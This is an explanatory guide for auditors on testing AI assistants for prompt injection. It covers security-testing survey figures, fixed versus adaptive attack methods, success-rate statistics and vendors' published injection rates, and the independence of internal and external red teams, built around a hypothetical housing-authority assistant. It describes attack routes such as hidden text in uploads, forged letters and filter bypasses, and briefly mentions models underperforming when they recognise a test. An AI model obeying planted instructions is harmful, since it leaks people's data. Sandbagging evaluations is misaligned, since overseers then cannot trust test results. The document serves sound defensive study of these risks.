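These two cases show that built-in assistants can be vulnerable, but not that customers failed to test them. Better evidence comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), in which 24% of organisations said they had assessed the security of their AI tools only once, while 40% said they did so periodically. An organisation that assesses a tool once will miss whatever the vendor adds later, as could have happened with the web search that Copilot Chat gained after the VA inspectors' review.

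Customers can't always test a vendor's AI feature themselves, since the vendor controls its system prompt and may not allow attacks on its service. They can ask the vendor for test results, try harmless planted instructions in a test account if the contract permits it, or leave the feature off. An auditor should ask for a list of AI features that vendors have added since the last approval. If the organisation has no such list, it probably hasn't tested those features.

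### What surveys show about testing rates

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on how many organisations check the security of their AI systems, and none of the six described here reports how many test specifically for prompt injection. Besides the surveys already mentioned, BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) covers one by SandboxAQ, and THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) covers one by Kiteworks. SandboxAQ and Kiteworks both sell security products.

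| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, with Accenture | 804 leaders in 92 countries | A process to assess AI tools' security before deployment | 64% |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the Home Office | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI | Security practices for the risks of AI | 24% |
| Check Point, in TechInformed | 1,042 security and IT professionals | No formal security testing of generative AI applications, or only ad hoc testing | 56% |
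| Cobalt, in Information Security Buzz | Security leaders and practitioners | Regular security assessments of AI deployments | 66% |
| SandboxAQ, in BetaNews | Over 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU | A full AI-specific security assessment | 28% |
| Kiteworks, in THE Journal | 225 security, IT and risk leaders | Red teaming of AI, education organisations only | 6% |

The Forum's 64% is up from 37% a year earlier, which suggests progress, but the Forum asked whether an organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools", and a questionnaire sent to the vendor could count. The sample also leans towards people who take security seriously. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the respondents as senior executives, academics, and cyber security leaders from civil society and the public sector. TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action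 to crack down on AI security risks* notes that the Forum published the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services.

The UK government's figure of 24% comes from a sample designed to represent the country's businesses, so it is the better guide to ordinary firms. It covers the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI when Ipsos surveyed them between August and December 2025. Some had no AI system to test yet, which probably lowers the figure. But "practices" could include a rule against pasting customers' data into a chatbot, so the share that had attacked their own systems may be far below 24%. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that a third of this group had no plans to introduce such practices.

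Check Point's 56% is more relevant because it concerns testing of generative AI applications. But it includes both organisations with no formal process and those that test ad hoc, and ad hoc tests may well include a few prompt injections.

The Kiteworks figure is the only one about red teaming, but it is also the weakest. If the survey's 225 respondents were split equally among its ten industries, about 22 worked in education, and the 6% figure represents one or two people. Cobalt reports that 33% of education organisations test the security of their generative AI. The gap between 6% and 33% may reflect question wording and small numbers as much as any difference in what schools and universities did.

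Testing firms can report what they find when they attack a system, but only for customers who have already decided to buy a test. Kroll completed more than 100 assessments involving generative AI in 2025 and says it "frequently" found prompt injection, without giving a rate. In one, its testers placed text over an image of an invoice, and a retailer's refund system approved the payment without the required manual review. In another, they got past an online pharmacy's filter for injection attacks and made its assistant give wrong information about drugs.

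Cobalt classed 32% of the flaws it found in tests of language-model applications as high or critical risk. This is a share of flaws, so it doesn't show how many applications are unsafe. Neither firm's results cover untested systems, which could be less safe because their owners are careless or safer because the systems do less. The count by Dai and colleagues in open-source agent projects is still more informative than any of these surveys about how many injection tests are missing.

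## What an adequate prompt injection test contains

An organisation that says in a survey that it tests for prompt injection may have typed ten attacks into a chat window, or paid specialists to attack its product for a month. The standards described earlier give an auditor little help in telling a good test from a poor one. *AI security testing*, part of an online guide from OWASP, the organisation behind the Top 10 list, describes a fuller procedure. An auditor can judge a test against its nine steps, which run from collecting attacks to rerunning the test.

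The housing authority's testers should first check that the assistant's controls work when nobody is attacking. Otherwise they can't tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. For example, the faulty approval screen releases any message after ten minutes, so a tester who saw a case file leave through it might wrongly attribute the leak to an attack.

### Every route into the model

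The testers then list every route by which outside text can reach the model.

| Route | Who could write the text | How a tester delivers an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The tenant, or someone using her login | Types it on the website |
| Uploaded letter or payslip | Anyone who sends the tenant a document | Uploads a real file, including text a reader can't see |
| Name of an uploaded file | Whoever named the file | Renames a harmless payslip |
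| Case file | Anyone whose letters staff have stored | Adds a letter to an invented tenant's file, then asks a question that makes the assistant open it |

The attack has to enter the system the same way a real document does. If a tester pastes the text of a letter into the chat window, she bypasses the program that extracts text from uploads and any filter that checks them. OWASP therefore recommends attacking the whole application, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in live use. The authority can do this safely on a copy of the system that contains only invented tenant records.

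For stored documents, testers should check separately whether the planted text reaches the model and whether the model acts on it. If the assistant never opened the case file, the model was not exposed to the attack, so the test does not show that it resisted.

### Goals and conditions for success

Each attack needs a goal and a condition that shows whether the attacker achieved it. The testers should write the condition down before they start, because otherwise they may be tempted to explain away an awkward result. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, defined its conditions before testing began.

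| Attacker's goal | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Read a neighbour's case file | The assistant requests a file that belongs to someone other than the logged-in tenant |
| Send the tenant's case file to a stranger | The assistant requests an e-mail containing the file to an address the tenant did not give |
| Divert a message the tenant asked for | The e-mail has a different recipient from the one she named |
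| Mislead the tenant | The reply gives a rent figure that differs from the tenancy record |

Most of these conditions concern actions because, as with the functional tests, a reply can look harmless even when the assistant has sent the e-mail. The last goal is an exception because the harm is the false reply itself.

Checks on words can also badly overstate an attack's success, because a reply that contains no refusal may still be useless to the attacker. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which researchers repeatedly sent a model the same harmful requests. The measured success rate was 100% when they only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when another model judged the answers, and about 42% in an informal review by hand.

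A much stricter check is possible when the goal is an action. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted an attack as successful only if the model called the right tool, with every number correct and any text almost identical to the target. A program could make the same comparison for the housing assistant using the log of tool requests.

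The testers should not rely on the assistant's own explanation of what it did. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested language models that screen job applicants. An unauthorised request or an instruction hidden in a CV reversed the model's decision in 93 comparisons, and in all 93 the model's stated justification contained new errors or contradictions. A housing officer who read only such an explanation might find it convincing.

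A test is also more useful if it records what the model requested separately from what the application allowed. If an approval screen stops the model from e-mailing a case file to a stranger, the model has still followed the injected instruction.

### Fixed attacks, then adaptive ones

Testers can begin with a fixed list of attacks, because it takes little effort and they can rerun it unchanged on every version. OWASP suggests collecting known attacks from public repositories or testing tools, removing any whose success the organisation would accept, and tailoring the rest. A general list may contain attacks meant to make a chatbot produce insults, whereas the housing test needs letters that target case files. Testers can also borrow attacks from public red-teaming competitions, such as the one in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They then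 vary each attack with synonyms, encodings and formatting, in case a filter recognises only the original wording.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *BrowseSafe++*, the researchers reset the simulated environment to the same starting point, insert an attack and run the agent. If the attack fails, one model reviews the agent's actions to work out why, and another rewrites the attack. The second model usually builds on its latest attempts, but sometimes returns to the original and the best versions to avoid getting stuck. A person can follow the same procedure by hand. The reset matters for the housing assistant too, since a hostile letter left in a case file could affect the next attempt.

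Kurakin and colleagues use a swarm of AI agents to search for attacks. The agents work in teams, each of which starts with a suggested strategy. An agent can score its own attacks, look at other agents' best attempts and leave notes on a shared whiteboard. The search stops when an attack gets a perfect score or the swarm runs out of budget.

An adaptive test has no natural end, so the testers have to decide how to limit their effort. For a related kind of attack, OWASP advises searching for as long as the likely attacker would be able and willing to. A violent former partner might spend a weekend trying to get one tenant's address, while criminals who want thousands of bank details might spend months. The test report should state how much effort the testers made, because a finding that no attack succeeded means little without that information.

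Even a long search that finds no successful attack may not show that a system is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, tested several combinations of model and defence with an automated adaptive attack. In most cases the attack program never scored above zero, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concludes that such a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

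### Why a fixed list misleads

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools for tasks such as e-mail and banking. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Researchers from the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one group of tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know an application in detail.

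The largest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks among these sources is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack to suit each defence, and against most of the defences it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

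Two of the defences reword the prompt to remind the model what the user asked for. Fixed attacks got past them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. A third defence trains the model on examples of attacks. Fixed attacks got past it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. The most resistant of four filters that look for hostile text let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

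These rates do not predict how often a stranger's letter would defeat the housing assistant. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters they could see each filter's confidence score. Someone who posts letters to a tenant would see far less. But the study still undermines the original claims, because a near-zero rate on a fixed list isn't evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts.

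A long list of attacks may also cover only a few kinds. One benchmark contains 208,095 attacks, all within four scenarios involving an e-mail assistant. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) compares nine benchmarks, including this one, and finds that most concentrate on visible, self-contained instructions that take effect at once. Far fewer attacks are hidden, split between two documents, triggered only by a later request or designed to leave a rule in the agent's memory.

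The same researchers, several of them at Microsoft, took 40 attacks that had all failed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and had another model rewrite them. Each new version took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the subject of the user's request and altered the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 succeeded, whereas a test using only the originals would have reported a success rate of 0%. The sample is small, and the researchers had picked the model partly because it resisted every original attack.

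Models have improved since Nasr and colleagues' study. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, even human-written attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet Kurakin and colleagues' swarm could still reliably get models to follow planted instructions, and it did better when stronger models ran it.

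That experiment probably made the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers turned off the protections that Google puts around Gemini, and the swarm's goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model may be less likely to refuse than theft. Still, a clean result with public tools is weak evidence that a system is secure, because the only openly available adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could reproduce had a very low success rate, even against older models.

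### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that met the success condition, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the testers upload 20 hostile letters 50 times each, and one letter works in 30 of its runs while the others never work. The overall rate is 3%, but an attacker who finds that letter will succeed 60% of the time.

The testers should report a success rate for each attack and each goal. The US researchers found an average success rate of 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. Attempts to steal data had a low success rate, but a successful one would do far more harm than the e-mail. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded and could also do serious harm.

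Each attack needs repeated runs because a model's output varies. If one try succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 - q. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 - q)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 - (1 - q)^k

If a tester uploads the same hostile letter 50 times and it never works, q could still be as high as about 5.8% at 95% confidence, by the method used earlier for the functional tests, since (1 - 0.058)^50 is about 0.05. At that rate, an attacker who sent the letter 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, so 50 failed attempts don't show that the letter is harmless.

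This calculation is valid for one letter because the repeated runs are a sample of the model's responses to that letter. It does not apply to a different letter, or to the same letter after the software team changes the prompt.

Repeated attacks in one benchmark succeeded less often than they would have if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in the benchmark, by the security firm Gray Swan, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%.

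The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average of easy and hard cases. If an attack works half the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, its average success rate is 5%. The formula then predicts success in over 99% of scenarios after 100 tries, but the attack can succeed in only one of the ten.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures improves with each try. The simplest solution is to measure repeated attempts directly. When the US researchers tried each of their five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

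### The assistant must still do its job

A defence that blocks every letter would stop every attack contained in one, but it would also make the assistant useless. The authority should rerun its functional test file with the defences on and count how many harmless letters the filters reject. It should also measure how often the assistant completes the tenant's task when an attack is present.

Chang and colleagues measured both attack success and task completion on their 40 rewritten attacks. A small filter model and a method that uses a language model to remove planted instructions each cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. But the agent completed 40% of the users' tasks with the filter and 90% with the other method. A third defence, which separates the model that plans actions from the one that reads outside text, had the lowest attack success rate at 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5%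 of the tasks.

A good test also includes instructions that the assistant should obey. In the hiring system that Roy and colleagues tested, an ordinary user could get an unqualified candidate shortlisted about 65% of the time when the prompt did not restrict what users could change. A rule forbidding all such changes cut this to 6%, as did a rule allowing them only for authorised users. But the first rule would also stop an administrator from making a legitimate exception, and testers who counted only attacks would miss this difference. The housing authority should also check that an officer can still send a case file to a tenant's solicitor when the tenant has agreed.

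### Controls around the model

Some of the most useful tests bypass the model. OWASP recommends sending forged requests straight to the system that controls access. For example, a tester logs in as one tenant and requests a neighbour's file directly from the case-file system. If the system returns it, the file was protected only by the model refusing such requests. The tester should also try to send a message to a forbidden address directly through the e-mail tool. These controls are ordinary software, so the results should not vary from run to run as a model's do.

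The approval screen depends on a person, so it needs a different test. OWASP suggests checking whether urgency, confusion or fatigue can lead a reviewer to approve something she would normally stop. The testers could place one suspicious message among 200 routine ones at the end of the day and see whether the housing officer notices it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) supports the use of controls outside the model, though it overstates the case. In more than 20,000 attacks, an adaptive attacker tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt through the chat window. The study compared nine configurations, from no defence to several defences at once. Every defence that relied on a model eventually failed when used alone. The longest-lasting one held out for 277 rounds of ten attacks, and the attacker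 often made almost no progress before suddenly succeeding. A filter in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the filter searched replies for exact text from the prompt and the scoring program did much the same. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, both could have missed it. The claim that every defence relying on the model "eventually broke" is also too strong. The combination of all the defences except the filter leaked only fragments in 5,000 attacks, and none scored high enough to contain a secret.

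Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing, and the abstract recommends the company's product. The study also covered only the model's written replies. A filter on the housing assistant's replies would not stop it from e-mailing a case file, so the authority would need a separate control on outgoing messages.

### The rates that developers publish

Developers report injection rates in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known limits. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 come from a later VentureBeat article. The rest come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

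| Model and date of the figures | Attack | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | On an agent that operates a graphical interface | Success on one attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Gray Swan's adaptive tool, on a coding agent | Success on one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
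| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | On a browser agent, in 129 scenarios | Attack success rate | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Direct, written by OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red | Share of attacks | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Indirect, through tools and outside content | Average attack success rate | 3.77% |

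This table is not a fair basis for ranking the two companies, because the attackers, settings and number of attempts all differ. Results vary widely even for a single model. In a coding setting, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 without safeguards failed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one. The indirect rate matters more to the housing authority, because its assistant reads strangers' letters.

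The method of counting successful attacks also matters. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its browser extension with improved safeguards, while Gray Swan's benchmark gave 63% for the same model. Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted the share of all attacks that worked. Gray Swan's figure is the rate at which an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded at least once. The two tests also used different attacks and settings, so the counting explains only part of the gap.

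Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, which had a rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts. But the benchmark behind the 2.0% figure uses 1,130 ready-made attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator. This fixed list has the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues identified. In the browser test, no successes in 129 scenarios would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample with one attempt each.

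The housing authority can use these figures to choose a model and decide which attacks to try first, but not as a substitute for testing its own application.

### When to test again, and what to admit

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. Roy and colleagues argue that a change to the model, prompts, interface, rules or permissions can undo the basis for an earlier decision to deploy. OWASP advises rerunning the test with updated attacks regularly, and at least before deployment.

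The authority could rerun its fixed list of attacks automatically after every change to the prompt, and repeat the adaptive test when the supplier replaces the model or the software team adds a tool. If the assistant began to read incoming e-mail, the list of routes would need a row for e-mail, and the testers would need new attacks for that route. Any attack that has worked belongs on the fixed list from then on.

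The report should also say what the testers left out. Under OWASP's rule that "coverage gaps are findings", a team that ran out of time before it reached the case files must list that route as untested. Otherwise, a manager who sees no failures under "case files" may assume that the testers tried that route, which is a common mistake. An auditor would still need a criterion before reporting the gap as a formal finding.

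### How much testing is enough

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue for a less demanding test, a rough check against the simple or common attacks that an average or reasonably knowledgeable user might try. At Singapore's Government Technology Agency, they tested two public chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made from them. The tests revealed risks early enough for the teams to address them before release. No test can guarantee safety, so the researchers see value in a modest one that many teams can run, but they warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk.

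Their test suited their chatbots. They checked written replies for offensive content, unqualified advice and political statements, but did not test for actions. If someone tricks such a chatbot into giving a rude answer, the agency is embarrassed but no case files are lost.

OWASP expects stronger resistance to attack where the potential harm is more severe. Making an attack take some effort mainly deters people who are playing around, which may be enough when the worst outcome is embarrassment. Where the harm could be severe, OWASP expects a system to withstand people who deliberately work at breaking it. Testing against a fixed list of common attacks does not show that it can, so these systems need adaptive testing.

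Adaptive testing can be expensive, and a small housing authority may have nobody who can build an adaptive attacker. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers keep theirs private for fear of misuse. The authority can still start with two skilled testers who spend several days revising hostile letters. They would be running an adaptive test, and would learn much more from it than from another thousand common attacks.

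Adaptive testing is most important when a system combines private data, outside content and the power to act. The housing assistant has all three, so a modest test is not enough. A chatbot that answers questions using the authority's public web pages, with no login and no tools, has none of them if only staff can edit those pages. Testing that chatbot with a few hundred common attacks would be reasonable.

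The authority could also remove one of the three, such as by blocking e-mail once the assistant has read an uploaded document. The testers could then spend less time on stolen case files and more on false answers, but they would still have to check whether data could leave another way. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant in which the model only printed text, without using a tool to send anything, but the terminal program that displayed the text sent customers' data out in a network request.

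## What separates a developer's red team from an independent one

Even if the software team that built the housing assistant followed every step of a good prompt injection test, an auditor could still doubt the result. The team would choose the targets, judge which attacks succeeded and decide when to stop, and a bad result would delay its own launch. An outside team has less at stake in those decisions, but it usually knows less about the system and has less time.

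### From choosing targets to approving the release

Companies that build the most capable models assess them largely with their own staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for these companies, says internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixes before a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that red teaming may also take place periodically, or after a change in the code, the infrastructure or the threats.

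A smaller team can work in much the same way. The housing authority's developers would list their targets, such as the case files and the e-mail tool, and agree on a version to test and an end date. They would then attack that version, grade the results, fix what they could and test again. The head of software would decide which remaining problems were serious enough to stop the release.

A team can make its result look better than it is without falsifying any record. Suppose it makes 400 attempts to get a case file sent to a stranger, and the model generates a request to send the e-mail in 20 of them. The table shows how three further decisions, applied cumulatively, reduce the reported success rate from 5% to zero.

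| Decision | Attempts counted | Successes counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Leave stored case files for the next round of testing | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Count only e-mails that got past the approval screen | 300 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Drop the remaining case because a programmer has fixed it | 299 | 0 | 0% |

Each decision has an innocent explanation. The team may plan to run another round of tests, and the approval screen is a real control. But people are more likely to accept these explanations when they want to launch on Monday. An auditor with the full log can add the excluded attempts back.

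The decision about when to stop testing can mislead even more. Suppose one hostile letter works 3% of the time, and the team uploads it 50 times. The chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%. If any attempt succeeds, the team changes a line of the prompt and runs the 50 attempts again. If the changes make no difference and the team allows itself up to five rounds, it has about a 71% chance of getting a clean round. It can then report, truthfully, that the final version withstood all 50 attacks. The auditor should therefore ask for the results of every round, including those before the last fix.

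The launch date also limits the test. If the programmers finish ten days late and the date doesn't move, the red team loses ten days. The auditor can compare the planned testing time with the actual time, and check whether anyone wrote down before the test which results would stop the release.

Finally, the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the testers' methods and resources, and the checks they made on the results. These details would show a reader some of the choices behind a 0% result, but not any rounds of testing that the developer left out.

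### First, second and third parties

A test is usually called first-party if the developer runs it, second-party if a contractor hired by the developer runs it, and third-party if a body independent of the developer runs it.

People use the label "third party" very differently. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include a colleague from another department. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing companies that develop the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) do not consider even a company's internal audit department independent enough to give credible assurance on its own.

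OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses the term "third party" for outside organisations that OpenAI offers to pay and whose publications it must approve. Under the definitions above, a paid test of this kind is a second-party test. The term would also cover an institute that paid for its own tests and published the results without needing approval, so a report that describes a product only as "third-party tested" leaves out who paid for the tests and whether the developer had to approve what was published.

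### The parts of independence

An auditor can ask about seven things instead, and for each of them there is usually a document to check.

- **Payment:** The contract shows whether the fee depends on the result. The tester's accounts show how much of its income comes from this client.
- **Choice of tester:** E-mails and tender documents show who chose the tester, which other firms the developer approached, and whether it dropped one after a bad report.
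- **Scope:** The test plan and its earlier drafts show who decided what to attack and who removed anything.
- **Access:** Account permissions and the list of documents supplied show what the testers could see.
- **Ownership of results:** The contract shows who keeps the attack prompts and responses, and whether the tester may hold a copy.
- **Publication:** The contract also shows who can change the report, delay it or stop it.
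- **Management:** The organisation chart shows the most junior manager in charge of both builders and testers. That manager's targets show whether a delayed launch would count against them.

The table applies these questions to three ways of testing the housing assistant.

| Part | The build team | The authority's security department | A hired firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Salaries from the project's budget | Salaries from the security budget | Fixed fee from the project's budget |
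| Choice of tester | Head of software | Head of security | Head of software |
| Scope | Build team | Security department | Head of software |
| Access | Code, prompts and logs | The same, on request | The website and a test account |
| Ownership of results | Build team | Security department | The authority |
| Publication | The authority | The authority | The authority, which may edit the report |
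| Shared manager | Head of software | Chief executive | None, but the head of software approves the invoice |

The build team is not independent in any of these respects. It may still have done excellent work, but the auditor can only tell by examining the work.

The security department and the build team work for the same company, so the department's test is also first-party. But the department has its own budget and sets its own scope, and its head loses nothing if the assistant launches a month late. The auditor should check whether this independence exists in practice. If the department has advised against three launches and the chief executive approved all three without recording a reason, its independence has had little effect.

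The hired firm comes from outside, but the head of software chose it, limited what it could attack and can rewrite its conclusions. The auditor should get the first draft directly from the firm and compare it with the final report. Some changes are legitimate. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, with their responses kept on record. But changing "three successful thefts of a case file" to "opportunities to strengthen document handling" would hide a finding.

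On these facts, the security department's test is better evidence than the hired firm's, although the usual labels suggest the opposite. Under a different contract, the firm's test could be the better evidence.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, the testers' work and the terms of the agreement are confidential, and testers may use their work for research and academic publication only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit that evaluates AI models, are among those that have published after such a review.

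OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these terms, because Brundage and colleagues report that contracts of this kind are usually secret. However, the published reports can't show whether OpenAI refused to approve any others. An auditor would need a list of everything testers submitted, with the decision on each.

### What each side does better

The best argument for a developer's own red team is that outsiders often can't do the same work. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. These evaluators also have a fraction of the developer's computing power, staff and specialised tools. Developers sometimes change the model during an evaluation without telling the evaluators. They may update it halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results, or replace it with a weaker version when their servers are busy. An internal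 team can find out about such changes from a colleague.

Internal testers also know where to look for weaknesses. A programmer who built the housing assistant may remember that it reads file names as well as files. An outside firm might take a week to discover that. But the programmer may never question her own design. If she believes the approval screen stops every unauthorised e-mail, she may not try to get past it.

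OpenAI argues that, for some tests, outsiders are more useful as reviewers than as testers. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a criminal could do with it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This is a reasonable arrangement for a very expensive experiment, but reviewers can only criticise the tests a developer has run, so they can't discover failures the developer didn't test for.

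The argument for outsiders starts with incentives. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues point to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, where they say commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and the manufacturer did too much of the certification itself. OpenAI itself says outside assessment protects against "self-confirmation".

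Outsiders can also bring knowledge that the developer lacks. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a system in ways nobody planned for. For example, a former housing fraud investigator might think of a forged letter that no programmer would think of.

But an outside tester can have reasons to be lenient too. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their criticism because they need the developer's cooperation to get access to its next model. A firm that hopes for another contract next year has a similar reason.

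Uninvited testers have fewer such ties. A researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary customer account has no obligation to the developer, not even to report the flaw, but she sees only what customers see, and her testing may break the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

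An unannounced test can also show how an organisation reacts to a stranger. Brundage and colleagues say that giving testers special treatment undermines tests of a company's wider controls, such as its monitoring for abuse. If the housing authority's staff know which account belongs to the hired firm, they may ignore alerts about it or watch it much more closely than other accounts.

### What outsiders can't see

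Depth of access often matters as much as time. With black-box access, a tester sends text to a model and sees only the reply. With white-box access, she can examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its internal calculations. Grey-box access is between the two. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators have only black-box access.

Black-box access limits what a tester can conclude from a failed attack in at least three ways.

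- She can't tell whether the model ignored the planted instruction or a filter removed it. If only the filter worked, a small change in wording might be enough to get past it. Testing a version without the filter would settle the question.
- She can't see how close the attack came. The model's probabilities for each next token would show whether a new wording had made the harmful action more likely, even if the action didn't happen. Without them, she has to search almost blindly.
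- She may not notice that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before an answer, so that they could look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, makes the same argument about the EU's powers to evaluate models. It supports a draft rule that would allow access to a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and everything the developer's employees can see. The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools".

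A tester with two weeks may have to stand in for thousands of attackers with years, and giving her more than black-box access partly makes up for the missing time. A developer could object that this produces unrealistic results, because a real attacker usually has only black-box access. The objection is partly right, since a black-box test over one weekend is the closest match for how often a stranger could succeed in that time. The tester should therefore report what access she had, so that nobody mistakes her success rate for a stranger's.

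White-box access is rarely realistic for the housing assistant, because the authority doesn't have the weights of the model it bought. It could still give a hired firm the system prompt, the application's code, the log of tool requests and a test copy with the approval screen switched off. With those, the firm could work out most of how a hostile letter causes a case file to leak. The authority could easily provide them under a confidentiality agreement, so an auditor should ask why a firm received only a test account.

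Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Internal and external testers both face this problem, and deeper access doesn't solve it.

### When an auditor can rely on internal tests

Financial auditors regularly have to decide whether to trust testing that a company has done on itself. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing controls, lets them use the work of internal auditors and other staff, but how much they can use depends on how competent and objective those people are. As the risk associated with a control rises, the auditors have to do more of the work themselves. The same approach would suit the housing assistant's test records.

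The auditor's first concern is whether the testers are competent, because a test by incompetent people has little value, however honest they are. The auditor can ask what injection flaws the testers have found in other systems. The test log is better evidence, because skilled testers change their attacks after each refusal, while beginners tend to repeat the same phrase with superficial changes such as capitalization.

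The auditor can use the seven parts of independence to judge a red team's objectivity. The security department might do well enough on these for the auditor to rely on much of its work. The build team would not, so the auditor would use its log as a starting point for their own tests.

The auditor then checks a sample of the work, which he must pick himself. Suppose the security department logged 2,000 attempts, and he picks 60 at random, reads their full records and grades them again. If he agrees with all 60 grades, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of wrong grades in the whole log. A sample of 60 is enough to catch careless grading, but it could easily miss a few hidden failures, so he should also read every attempt that the testers reclassified or excluded.

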